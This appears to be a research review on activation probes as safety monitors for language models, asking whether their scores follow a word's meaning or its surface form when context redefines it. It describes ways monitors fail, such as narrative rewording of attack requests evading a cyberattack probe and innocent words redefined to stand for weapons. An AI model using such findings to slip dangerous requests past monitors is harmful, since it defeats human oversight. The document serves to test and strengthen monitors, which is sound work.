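# Do activation probes for dangerous concepts still work when context changes what a word means?

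## What a probe reads, and how to tell a word from its meaning

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal numbers as input and returns a score for some concept. The concept can be nearly anything people can label, such as spam, deception, envy, weapons, or the intent to attack a computer system. Probes are attractive as safety monitors because they need little extra computation, since the model has already computed the numbers while answering. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind the probes that Google uses to catch requests for cyberattack help in its Gemini models.

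But the same word can mean different things in different contexts. "Anthrax" is a disease that has been used as a weapon, and it is also a metal band. A programmer who kills a process only stops a program. A monitor that reacts to the word alone will flag the concert review and the programming question, and it will miss a dangerous thing that goes by an ordinary name. Specially designed tests are needed to find out whether a probe's score depends on the word or on its meaning.

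### From text to activations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's list of numbers in a fixed table. The list has 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, and 5,120 in Qwen2.5-32B, a larger one from Alibaba. Context has no effect at this stage, so "Anthrax" gets the same numbers in a concert review as in a hospital report.

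The numbers then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in the case of Llama. Each layer has two parts. Attention lets a token take in information from the tokens before it, weighting some heavily and others hardly at all. A small neural network, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites what was there; both add their output to a running total. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, write the step from one layer to the next as

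h(t, ℓ) = h(t, ℓ−1) + Attn(t, ℓ) + MLP(t, ℓ)

where h(t, ℓ) is the state of token t after layer ℓ. The running total is the residual stream, and the list of numbers for one token at one layer is an activation. Most probes read the residual stream, and some read the output of attention or of the MLP before it joins the total.

Context reaches an activation only through attention, which draws only on earlier text. A sentence that gives a word a new meaning can therefore change that word's activations only where it appears later in the text. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) show how much probes depend on this context. They trained probes for four abstract concepts (ambition, investigation, democracy and envy) on the last token of short texts. The probes performed at about chance on the numbers from the lookup table and far better on every later layer.

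### The score

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation h by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

s = w·h + b

The weights w define a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the score measures how far the activation lies along it. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, points out that moving the activation at right angles to w therefore does not change the score. Context could change a word's activation greatly without changing a given probe's score, if all the movement were at right angles to w.

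There are two common ways to find w, and both leave the language model itself untouched. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts w and b until p is high on the harmful examples and low on the harmless ones. In formal terms it minimises the average of −log p over harmful examples and −log(1 − p) over harmless ones, usually with a penalty on large weights. A score of zero corresponds to a probability of one half. The other method, difference of means, needs no optimisation. It averages the activations of the harmful examples, averages those of the harmless ones, and takes the line from one average to the other as the direction:

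w = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

A few hundred examples are enough to fit a probe. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, fitted difference-of-means probes on 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that 100 examples per class suffice across 12 models. It also found that two reasonable ways of extracting activations from the same layer gave directions almost at right angles, and that removing one left the other nearly intact. It is therefore imprecise to speak of "the" harmfulness direction of a model. A probe is also specific to its layer. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026), a direction extracted at an early layer does not transfer to late ones. A probe's read point is the layer, component and token position from which it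 takes its input.

A monitor needs one verdict for a text with many tokens, so it has to combine the token scores, a step called pooling. The simplest rules take the average score, the highest score, or the last token's score. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared six rules, including weighted averages in which some tokens count for more. The choice of rule affects how much a single word can change the verdict. Suppose that in a text of 20 tokens, one alarming word scores 9.0 and each of the other 19 tokens scores −1.0 (invented numbers). The highest score is 9.0, and the average is (9 − 19)/20, or −0.5. With a cut-off at zero, the same probe weights applied to this text raise an alarm if the monitor uses the highest score, but not if it uses the average.

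The threshold is the cut-off score above which the monitor raises a flag. Schwarz set it at the fifth percentile of the scores of 100 further harmful requests, so that the monitor would catch about 95% of similar requests. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful items that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags.

AUROC, the measure that papers report most often, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. AUROC is useful, but a probe can score well on it and still miss many cases when few false positives are allowed. McKenzie and colleagues tested probes on conversations where mistakes could do real damage. One probe averaged more than 0.95 AUROC on the development data, but on the test data, their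 best probe caught 43% of the cases at a threshold that allowed only 1% false positives. A threshold chosen on one dataset can also work poorly on another. Tsatsos set one to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in one collection, and on a second collection it caught between 19% and 34% of the toxic ones, depending on the model.

### Training data, and what the labels leave open

The simplest probes for dangerous concepts are trained to separate harmful requests from everyday instructions. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 such probes, one for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as weapons, data theft and employment scams. Each probe was trained on ten harmful prompts and ten ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public collection. The probes were highly accurate on held-out prompts from the same sources. The team then ranked the words in other texts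 by probe score. For the weapons probe at one layer, "terrorism" was in the top ten with a score of 0.88, but "the" scored 0.94 and "Halifax" scored 0.93.

Builders of real monitors choose their harmless examples more carefully. Kramár and colleagues trained their cyberattack probes on short attack requests that security experts had collected and labelled. For harmless examples, they used random user traffic and "hard negatives", which are harmless security questions that look like attacks on the surface, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. They also added synthetic multi-turn conversations, some that escalate into an attack and some that only seem about to. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) generated the training set for a chemical-weapons probe from written rules. A language model broke a list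 of prohibitions into single rules, and the team combined each rule with a persona, expert or amateur, and a situation, such as role-play or an appeal to authority. For each combination, a model wrote one request for forbidden information and one legitimate question on a related topic.

Each label in such a set applies to a whole prompt or exchange, while the probe scores every token. Exchanges in the weapons data of He and colleagues average about 3,000 tokens, and a single yes-or-no label doesn't indicate which tokens made the exchange harmful. If a few technical terms appear in most harmful exchanges, the probe can easily fit the labels by giving those terms high scores. He and colleagues identify this as the source of the false alarms they saw when sensitive terms appeared in harmless contexts. The alarms persisted even though the earlier training data already contained plenty of benign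 text from the same field, so they blame how the probe combines tokens as well as the data.

A simplified picture shows what the labels can and cannot settle. Suppose that a text's activation contains one component u for the dangerous word and another, m, for the dangerous meaning, at right angles to each other. Let x be +1 if the word is dangerous and −1 if not, and let y be the same for the meaning. Ignoring everything else, h = x·u + y·m, and the score is

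s = x(w·u) + y(w·m) + b

Suppose that in the training set dangerous words always have dangerous meanings, so that x = y throughout. The score then reduces to x(w·u + w·m) + b, and training can determine only the sum in the brackets. A probe that reads only the word fits the labels as well as one that reads only the meaning. How much a probe relies on each depends on the fitting method. With difference of means, w points along u + m, so the word and the meaning contribute to the score in the ratio ‖u‖² to ‖m‖². The component that is larger in the activations dominates the score, even if the labeller had the other one in mind.

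An exploratory post on the forum LessWrong by Maruyama and Pace suggests that a probe can score well from vocabulary alone. They computed difference-of-means directions for several kinds of harm at 39 training snapshots of one model, Olmo 3 7B. AUROC was already about 0.9 at the start of training, when the weights were close to random and the model could hardly have represented harm, so the directions were picking out vocabulary. When a language model rewrote the test prompts in different words with the same meaning, AUROC at those early snapshots fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. By the end of training, AUROC was high on the reworded prompts too, so probes on the finished model do seem to detect more than vocabulary.

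Hard negatives help because they break the rule that x = y. Removing examples that can be labeled from particular words alone also helps. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write their training texts and found that its first attempts relied on particular words. They therefore generated the texts in stages, starting from varied situations, and then used a simple word-counting classifier to find and drop examples in which words like "minor" or "trivial" revealed the label.

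### Rebinding

Hard negatives don't cover cases where a word changes meaning. In the Equifax question, "breach" and "exploit" have their usual meanings, and only the purpose is harmless. In a review of an Anthrax concert, "Anthrax" is the name of a band. This difference affects which probe scores are correct. A probe for the topic of biological agents should fire on a history of anthrax research, but a probe for harmful intent should not. Neither should fire on the concert review.

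Rebinding happens when the text given to a model changes what a word stands for. It can be declared or demonstrated. A declared rebinding states the new meaning as a rule, such as "In this article, Anthrax always refers to the band" or "In this manual, to kill a process means to stop it." A demonstrated rebinding leaves the reader to work out the new meaning from usage. For example, a concert review shows that "Anthrax" means the band by discussing the drummer, the second encore and the poor sound at the back of the hall.

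These examples are easy because both second meanings are common. A model has surely seen them in training, and the context only has to select one. A text can also give a word a meaning that is in no dictionary. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model is told that "letter" means "mouse". Across 870 word pairs, such instructions raised the average probability of the substituted word from 0% to 59%. Invented meanings are harder for a probe. The model's weights already hold information about the band from training, but only the prompt links "letter" to "mouse", so that link can reach the activations only through attention.

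### Four cells and two failures

A word's usual meaning can be dangerous or harmless, and so can its meaning in a given text. That gives four combinations, and a test has to include all of them.

A public-health report on anthrax uses a dangerous word with its dangerous meaning, while a review of a concert by the band Anthrax uses the same word with a harmless meaning. In a review of a band with an innocuous name, both the word and its meaning are harmless. In the fourth case, context makes an everyday word stand for something dangerous. A high probe score is correct in the first and fourth cases and wrong in the other two.

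The usual test of a probe compares harmful requests with everyday instructions, so the dangerous word and the dangerous meaning are either both present or both absent. This leaves out the two cases where a probe can fail. It can raise a false alarm when the word appears without the meaning, or miss the meaning when the word is absent.

False alarms are well documented. XSTest, a public collection that many of these studies use, has 250 safe prompts with alarming vocabulary ("How can I kill a Python process?") and 200 unsafe prompts with the same vocabulary. Wang and colleagues trained probes on standard malicious and benign data, and the probes flagged 40 to 80% of the safe prompts. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest itself, where alarming words occur in both classes, and tested them on a different benchmark, where they flagged 0 to 3% of ordinary instructions but 29 to 42% of benign prompts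 that sound harmful. The false alarm rate also depends partly on which errors the designers tolerate. When Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold, they gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, but gave a false alarm on a hard negative (a benign prompt that resembles an attack) less than half the weight of a miss.

There has been less research on probes missing harmful content because it is phrased in innocent words. The closest evidence in Kramár and colleagues' data comes from attack requests that a language model rewrote as narratives, which were checked to make sure they still drew harmful answers. The probe the team selected for further work missed 42% of these, compared with 9% of short, direct attack requests. A narrative changes much more than one word's meaning, so this result shows only that rewording a request can make an otherwise good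 probe miss it.

An invented example shows how the two failures can sit together in one probe that looks good on paper. Suppose that its average scores in the four cells are these:

| | Dangerous meaning | Harmless meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous word | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Harmless word | 0.5 | −2.0 |

The word effect is the difference between the row averages. The dangerous word averages 3.25 and the harmless word −0.75, which makes 4.0. The meaning effect is the difference between the column averages, 2.25 and 0.25, which makes 2.0. So this probe does respond to meaning, but it responds twice as strongly to the word. (The two effects are averages. Meaning moves the score by 1.5 when the word is dangerous and by 2.5 when it is harmless.)

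With a threshold of 1.0, the probe correctly flags the 4.0 and passes the −2.0, but it also flags the 2.5, a false alarm, and passes the 0.5, a miss. It still ranks each word's meanings correctly, with 4.0 above 2.5 and 0.5 above −2.0. The errors occur because both words are on one scale, where a harmless use of the dangerous word scores higher than a dangerous use of the harmless one. No threshold can fix both errors, because any threshold low enough to catch the 0.5 also flags the 2.5.

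If each cell counts as one item, AUROC for meaning compares each of the two dangerous items with each of the two harmless ones. The dangerous item scores higher in three of the four comparisons and lower in the other (0.5 against 2.5), so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC for the word is 1.0. The ordinary test compares only the 4.0 with the −2.0, and its AUROC is also 1.0. The gap between those two scores is 6.0, the sum of the word effect and the meaning effect, but the gap alone doesn't show how much comes from each.

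Real probes show the same combination of decent ranking and a useless threshold. Schwarz paired harmful requests with legitimate ones on the same topic. Five probes scored the harmful request above its partner in roughly 83 to 93% of pairs, but thresholds set on the training data blocked between 69 and 99% of the legitimate requests. The paired requests differ in what the user asks for, not in what a word refers to, so this comparison is related to the four-cell test but can't replace it.

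### The controls

A probe's score can differ between cells for reasons unrelated to the word or its meaning, so filling the cells is not enough.

A test must first show, from the model's behaviour on each item, that the model is using the new meaning. If the model ignores the redefinition and a probe's score doesn't change, the probe is correctly reflecting the model's state and shouldn't be counted as failing. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, ran a similar check for spam. They asked the model whether each email was spam, compared the strength of its "Yes" with that of its "No", and kept only the emails it classified correctly. They concede that this filter is permissive, since an item passes even if the model only slightly favours the correct answer. For redefined words, the equivalent step is to ask a question whose answer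 depends on the new meaning and keep the items the model gets right, preferably by a clear margin.

Texts being compared need the same phrasing, because phrasing can affect a probe's score separately from the words and their meaning. Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content of malicious prompts with innocent content but kept the grammar, so that a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. Their probes still classified most of the results as malicious. When the team rephrased the same innocent content, most of the false alarms disappeared. Declared rebinding is especially prone to this problem because the declaration adds a sentence with an unusual form. The comparison text should therefore include a sentence of the same form that leaves the dangerous meaning in place. Abdelwahab and colleagues offer a workable method for matching texts in general. They used sentences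 from old novels as templates and had a language model write two new texts from each, one with the concept and one without.

A text-only baseline measures how well a classifier can do without activations. Tsatsos trained one on only short character sequences, using the same examples as the probes. On XSTest it reached an AUROC of 0.73, while the probes reached 0.88 to 0.93. On the second benchmark it reached 0.64, and one of the four probes was only 0.03 better. In a test of rebinding, the baseline should receive the whole text, including the context that changes the word's meaning. If a review mentions guitars and encores, a classifier that only counts words can use them to label "Anthrax" as harmless, and a probe that does no better may be relying on the same cues.

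With 4,096 numbers per activation and 450 training texts, a flat boundary can almost always separate the texts under any labelling, even a meaningless one, so perfect accuracy on the training texts doesn't show that a probe has found a real link between activations and labels. To test for such a link, Abdelwahab and colleagues shuffled the training labels, retrained the probe and tested it on the original data. They did the same with scrambled input text. If accuracy drops sharply in both cases, the probe's original success depended on a real link. But that link may be with the texts' vocabulary rather than their meaning, and this control can't distinguish the two.

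The test prompts should use alarming words that did not appear in training. If "kill" appears in both sets, a probe can do well by fitting that one word in its various settings. Tsatsos sorted XSTest into eight groups, each combining safe prompts with the unsafe ones that share their alarming words, then trained on seven groups and tested on the eighth, rotating until every group had been tested. For rebinding, the replacement words should be held out too, because a probe trained on a hundred prompts about "Anthrax" the band, all labelled "harmless", may only have memorised an exception.

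## Do models adopt a new meaning when told to? Behavioural experiments

A probe that keeps its old score after a word is redefined has failed only if the model adopted the new meaning, so the first step is to check whether it did. Researchers have mostly studied this with harmless material, such as mice and letters, the value of π and people's taste in music. Dangerous words could be harder to redefine, because a model with safety training may refuse to adopt the new meaning.

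### One declaration and one sentence of usage

The letter-and-mouse experiment mentioned earlier is a fairly clean test of declared rebinding. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky took ten nouns, ten verbs and ten adjectives and formed all 870 ordered pairs of different words. For each pair, they told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as if it were the other, then gave it an unfinished sentence and recorded how likely each word was to come next.

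One such sentence is "The cat chased the tiny gray ___". With no redefinition, the natural word (here "mouse") had an average probability of 18% across the pairs. After the model read a rule such as "letter" means "mouse", that average fell to 2%, while the average for the redefined word (here "letter") rose from 0% to 59%. Telling the model the reverse, that "mouse" means "letter", did not make it prefer "letter" in the cat sentence. It did make both words somewhat likelier, probably because a word that has just appeared in a prompt tends to become likelier later on.

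The next step added one more sentence between the declaration and the unfinished sentence. It was either ordinary ("The mouse eats crumbs") or anomalous, with the other word in the same slot ("The letter eats crumbs"). Nothing in the prompt linked it to the declaration. Without a declaration, the anomalous sentence had almost no effect, so a single demonstration did not rebind the word. In the cat example, it raised "mouse" by about 5 percentage points and barely changed "letter". After a declaration, the same sentences could have a large effect.

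| Relation to the declaration | Declaration | Inserted sentence | Effect on the completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing | "letter" means "mouse" | The letter eats crumbs | Almost none |
| Competing | "letter" means "mouse" | The mouse eats crumbs | Reversal: "mouse" overtakes "letter" |
| Contradicting | "mouse" means "letter" | The letter eats crumbs | Reversal: "letter" overtakes "mouse" |
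| Compatible | "mouse" means "letter" | The mouse eats crumbs | "mouse" loses ground but stays ahead |

The inserted sentence implies the opposite rule in the contradicting case. In the competing case it implies no new rule and only uses the ordinary word for the animal, but that was enough to undo the declaration. Earlier work by Camassa and Shiller, which Goworek and Dubossarsky cite, had used repeated contradictory examples to draw models away from an instruction.

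It is less clear that meaning caused the reversals. In both, the word that gained was the one the inserted sentence had just used. When the experiment was repeated with four other wordings of the declaration, on 56 word pairs, that word gained about as much in unfinished sentences where it didn't fit as in those where it did. A tendency to repeat recent words could therefore account for much of the reversal, but not all of it, because the inserted sentences had little effect when no declaration came first. The reversals appeared under all four wordings, though their strength varied. The weakening in the compatible case is less reliable, since the change ranged from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 7 across the wordings.

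The experiment covers one model and one inserted sentence at a time. The 870 pairs reuse the same 30 words and 30 unfinished sentences, so they amount to far fewer than 870 independent trials. The instruction tells the model how to read a word, but the test records which word it writes. A person told to read "letter" as "mouse" could follow the instruction and still write "mouse" after "tiny gray".

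### Resistance and model size

Early work found that models often kept the meanings they had learned in training. In 2022, Min and colleagues found that randomly assigning the labels in a model's worked examples often made little difference to its performance. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found that models relied on the labels' ordinary meanings instead of a newly specified mapping. Goworek and Dubossarsky cite both studies as evidence that models use context selectively.

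Larger models seemed to be worse at adopting a new meaning. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a collection of tasks on which larger models do worse, includes a redefinition task submitted by Xudong Shen. A typical item redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit, with 4 and 3 as the options. The smallest model in every family did better than guessing, but in over half of the families the largest did only as well as guessing, or worse.

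Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Scale*, found a similar trend in 19 later models. They redefined physical and mathematical constants and units of measure, and counted "anchored" answers, which would have been right before the redefinition. In the hardest condition, they redefined a constant as one of a very different size, such as π as Planck's constant, and asked questions that needed several reasoning steps. Llama 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters gave anchored answers to 20%, 33% and 53% of these questions in free form. With multiple-choice options, the figures were 20%, 73% and 93%. But when the researchers set a constant to an absurd negative number and asked only for its first digit, the same three models almost never gave an anchored answer in free form.

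So a model can repeat a new value and still not use it when it has to reason. The trend with model size calls for some caution. There were only 15 constants, so each answer changes a score by almost 7 percentage points. A model can also fall back only on answers it can produce, and the smallest Llama could produce fewer of them to begin with. Some of the hard questions are also doubtful tests of adoption. One asks for the Earth's surface area after π is redefined, but redefining a symbol doesn't change the Earth's size.

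Newer models follow stated definitions much more reliably, at least on simple items. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested three current models on 1,244 items from the 2023 redefinition task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8% of them and its GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so on only 63.0%. With the redefinition removed, both OpenAI models went back to the usual meaning about 98% of the time, so the redefinition was what changed their answers. The old rule that bigger models resist more no longer holds for the best systems, but a tester can't assume that a given model will comply.

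*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) reports "decision stickiness" in models that annotate text, but also that models confidently apply incorrect definitions when a prompt supplies them. The second tendency helps with a probe test, which needs the model to accept a definition that is wrong by ordinary standards.

### Definitions in real documents

In real documents, a definition may be pages away from the word it defines, or missing from the excerpt the model is given. Wu and Xiao give the example of a distribution contract that defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in an exhibit. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. A model given only this clause may wrongly conclude that the distributor must also report a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list.

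Wu and Xiao measured such errors with multiple-choice questions based on the invented vocabularies of a trading desk and a restaurant group. Without the definitions, GPT-6 Astra got 36.5% of the questions about redefined common words wrong, compared with 12.7% for made-up words and 4.2% for words in their usual sense. Redefined words were harder than made-up ones, presumably because the familiar meaning offers a plausible wrong answer.

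Supplying the definition fixed nearly all of this. On a larger set of 761 such questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 70% correctly without the definition and 97% with it. When the model instead wrote its own explanation of each term, without seeing the source, it reached only 71%, because the explanations corrected 86 answers but made 79 correct ones wrong.

Real contracts were harder. Across 1,500 questions, adding the definition raised GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy from 79% to 84%. It fixed 163 of the 320 errors but turned 83 correct answers into wrong ones. Some of the remaining errors are not failures to adopt a meaning, because some definitions refer to other parts of the contract and some of the questions, which a language model drafted, are faulty. On a separate set of 671 contract questions written around the definitions, accuracy rose from 77% to 98% with the original contract text. Whether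 the model adopts a definition depends heavily on what it has to do with the definition to answer the question.

### A value that changes during a conversation

In the experiments so far, the new meaning conflicts mainly with what the model learned in training. In a long conversation, it can also conflict with something the user said earlier. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Context Changes*, using variables whose values change. The task is simpler than redefining a word, because "my favourite music" keeps its meaning when its value changes from folk to classical, but the model must still replace one association with another.

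The simplest prompts contained several assignments to the same variable, scattered among unrelated lines, and ended with a question about its current value. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect when the variable never changed. With two old values, it answered 91% of 20-line prompts and 70% of 80-line prompts correctly. With eight old values, accuracy fell to 51% and 38%, respectively. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable. Larger models handled more updates, but with 64 old values in a 320-line prompt, GPT-4o still gave an old value on 7 of 50 prompts.

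Newer models often fail when the updates depend on one another. In logs of 2,048 warehouse and software-release operations, GPT-5.6 Sol reported the current state correctly in 9 of 40 cases. Claude Opus 4.8 was correct in 18 of 40, and nine of its other attempts hit the output limit. Both models answered all 40 questions correctly when given the final state directly.

The team also built 1,200 conversations about preferences for meals, music and ways of learning. Qwen2.5-7B answered with an outdated preference in 49% of them and Llama-3.1-8B in 53%. These rates are high partly because many conversations mention the old preference again shortly before the question. In one, a user switches from "visual" to "reading" as a learning style and later remarks that "visual" is no longer current. When asked for the latest choice, Qwen answered "visual". In a controlled comparison, moving such a remark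 closer to the question raised Qwen's rate of outdated answers from 14.8% to 36.7%, while GPT-4o made no such errors. Here too, mentioning an old word late in the conversation can make a model return to it, even when the user states that it no longer applies.

#### A probe that finds the right value behind a wrong answer

An old answer might mean that the model has lost the update. Guo and colleagues tested this with a linear probe on the final layer, at the position where the answer begins. The probe had to pick the current value from 21 candidates:

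q(v | h) = softmax(Wh + b)_v

where h is the activation, rescaled so that each of its numbers has a comparable spread, W and b are the learned weights and constants, and the softmax turns the 21 scores into probabilities that add up to one. The team split the conversations into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and rotated until they had tested every part.

When the model answered with an old value, the probe still gave the current value an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen and 82.2% in Llama. As a control, the researchers retrained the probe 2,000 times, each time with randomly reassigned value labels. The scores fell to 3.2–6.4%, close to the 4.8% expected from guessing among 21 values, so the probe's flexibility doesn't explain the result. However, after adjustment for prompt length, the probe's scores were about 7 points lower on these failures than on correct answers.

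The same activation must also carry the old value, since the model's answer comes from it. The probe and the model's output layer can therefore read different values from one activation. The probe shows only that a linear classifier can find the current value, not that the model uses it.

Further experiments suggest that the trouble often lies in selection. Guo and colleagues raised the attention scores at the current value and lowered them at the old ones, using a program that already knew which was which. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 42% to 89%, and it kept every answer that had been right before. A simplified one-layer model shows how old values could win by numbers. If the current value has attention score s_c and the k old ones have scores s_1 to s_k, then

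P(current) / P(any old value) = e^(s_c/T) / (e^(s_1/T) + … + e^(s_k/T))

with T a constant that sets how sharply attention favours high scores. Each additional old value makes the denominator larger, even if nothing happens to the current one. With eight old values and equal scores, the current value would win only one time in nine. Qwen did much better than that, so it does give the latest value some preference, but not enough.

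The loss can also happen gradually. In Pythia-160M, a very small research model, the team cut conversations off at successive points and asked the question at each. In 39 of the 121 failures, the model already favoured the old value right after the update. In the other 82, it did so only after more text. The probe's average probability for the current value fell from 0.81 just after the update to 0.35 at the final question.

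### Measuring adoption item by item

These results show that a single check at the start of a probe experiment is not enough. A model may accept a redefinition on one item and not on the next, and a later sentence in the same text may reverse it. Testers therefore need to measure the model's behaviour on every item, at the point where the probe reads. They can do this without affecting the probe by adding a question after the passage, which leaves the activations within the passage unchanged.

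Experiments should record the difference in probability between the answer that fits the new meaning and the one that fits the old. Asking the model how sure it is would not help much. When Wu and Xiao left out the definitions of redefined common words, DeepSeek V4 Flash's stated confidence separated its wrong answers from its right ones with an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

Question format also matters. In the hardest tests by Stringli and colleagues, multiple-choice options, which included the old answer, increased anchoring. Guo and colleagues saw the opposite on another set of preference questions. Qwen2.5-7B was about equally accurate in both formats, but old values made up 82% of its errors in free-form answers and 29% in multiple choice. It is safest to use the same format for the redefined items and their controls, and to include more than one kind of question.

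Testers should report items that fail the check separately instead of discarding them. In the preference conversations, models gave wrong answers while their activations still carried the right value, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the new meaning is absent. If a danger probe keeps its old score on such an item, the score may be correct because the model hasn't adopted the new meaning, or the probe may be missing a meaning that another probe could find.

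## How internal representations move when context redefines words

A model's weights stay fixed while it reads a prompt, so if it adopts a new meaning for a word, the difference must be somewhere in its activations. Drift is the change in the activations for the same words when the context changes. A probe can follow a redefinition only if the drift reaches the token the probe reads and is in a direction that changes the probe's score. Researchers have measured drift in several ways, though mostly with harmless words such as "bank", "apple" and the days of the week.

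### One word in two sentences

Ordinary ambiguity is the simplest case. Attention gives "bank" different activations depending on earlier words such as "river" or "deposit". In 2019, Ethayarajh found that a word's activations are more specific to their context in the upper layers of a model. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that a linear readout of word representations in two older models, BART and T5, recovered the current properties and relations of the things described in a text. Editing those representations changed what the models wrote next in predictable ways.

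Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, traced ambiguous words through every layer of three models, from the small GPT-2 to Qwen2.5-32B. For each word they took two sentences with different senses and measured the cosine distance between the word's two activations:

d = 1 − (h_A·h_B) / (‖h_A‖ ‖h_B‖)

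The cosine distance is 0 if the activations point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. In Qwen, the median distance was 0.38 in the early layers, 0.63 in the middle and 0.42 in the late ones. The other two models showed the same rise and partial fall. But the next-word predictions kept growing further apart up to the last layers. So late in the network, the two activations of "bank" looked fairly similar but led to very different predictions. Cosine distance combines thousands of dimensions into one number, so it can miss a difference that strongly affects the model's output.

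Not all of this distance comes from meaning. As a control, Scott and colleagues compared "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" with "cat" in "The mouse chased the cat". In the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B, the median distance was 0.22 for these reordered pairs and 0.55 for the ambiguous words. A better control would have used "bank" in the same sense in two differently worded sentences. Some of the test sentences also put the clue after the ambiguous word, where it can't affect that word's representation. In "The bank of the river was muddy", only "The" comes before "bank", and the model's attention doesn't cover later words such as "river". Other pairs, such as "The dark cloud" and "The data cloud", put the clue first.

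The same problem affects their swap test, in which they moved activations between paired sentences. Swaps in late layers carried over about 95% of the ten most likely next words. But one example pair was "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". These sentences are identical up to and including "bank", so the word has the same activation in both, and swapping it could not change anything. The distances are better evidence than the swaps, and they support the modest conclusion that the same word can have quite different activations in different contexts, especially in the middle layers.

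### Tying a name to what it stands for

For a word like "bank", context selects a meaning that the model learned in training. When a prompt invents a meaning for a word, the model has to connect the word to that meaning from the prompt alone. Researchers call this binding.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied it with short texts that place one person, Alice, in the capital of France and another, Bob, in the capital of Thailand. To answer where Bob lives, a model has to keep Bob with Thailand and Alice with France. They proposed that the model adds a matching tag to both members of each pair:

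activation of the name = f_E(e) + b_E(k)
activation of the country = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here e is the name, a is the country, and k is the number of the pair. The f terms represent the items and the b terms are the tags. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose tag matches Bob's.

To test the formula, they estimated the difference between the first and second country tags by averaging over many texts, then added it to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's. If the formula is right, this swaps the tags without changing the countries, so the model should now place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. In LLaMA-30B, accuracy on the original pairs fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the tags on both the names and the countries restored it to at least 97%, because the tags matched again. Using random vectors instead had almost no effect.

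This matters for probes because a tag does not itself encode the word's new meaning. Suppose a text states that "the parcel" is a bomb. If the model handles the definition by binding, the activation at a later "parcel" could contain the word's ordinary meaning and a tag, while the information about the bomb stays at the token "bomb" until later text requires it. A weapons probe applied at "parcel" might then give a low score even though the model would answer correctly if asked what the parcel is. This is a conjecture, since Feng and Steinhardt worked with names and countries rather than redefined words.

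Later studies found that tags explain only part of how models bind items to attributes. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found directions that encode the order in which items appear and that affect which attribute the model recalls. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models, from 2 to 72 billion parameters, on longer lists of clauses such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". It found that a model can answer "Who loves pie?" by using the position of the right clause, by using "pie" to find the name bound to it, or by following a pointer that leads directly to "Ann". In lists of 20 clauses, position controlled the answer near the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle, where the models relied more on the other two mechanisms. A formula combining all three matched the models' next-word probabilities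 with 95% agreement.

The direct pointer exists because a token can't attend to later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at "Tim" can't contain "tea", which comes later. Even when a redefined word appears after its definition, the model may leave the explanation in the activations at the earlier tokens and retrieve it only when needed.

A probe can be designed to read the binding itself. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, extracted statements such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse) from the activations for "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." Their probes were trained on simple template sentences but still worked when the same facts appeared in short stories or in Spanish. The extracted statements also matched the text in three situations where the model's answers did not: prompt injections, planted backdoors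 and gender bias. Similarly, Guo and colleagues found that when a preference had been updated, a probe recovered the current value in many cases where the model gave an outdated answer.

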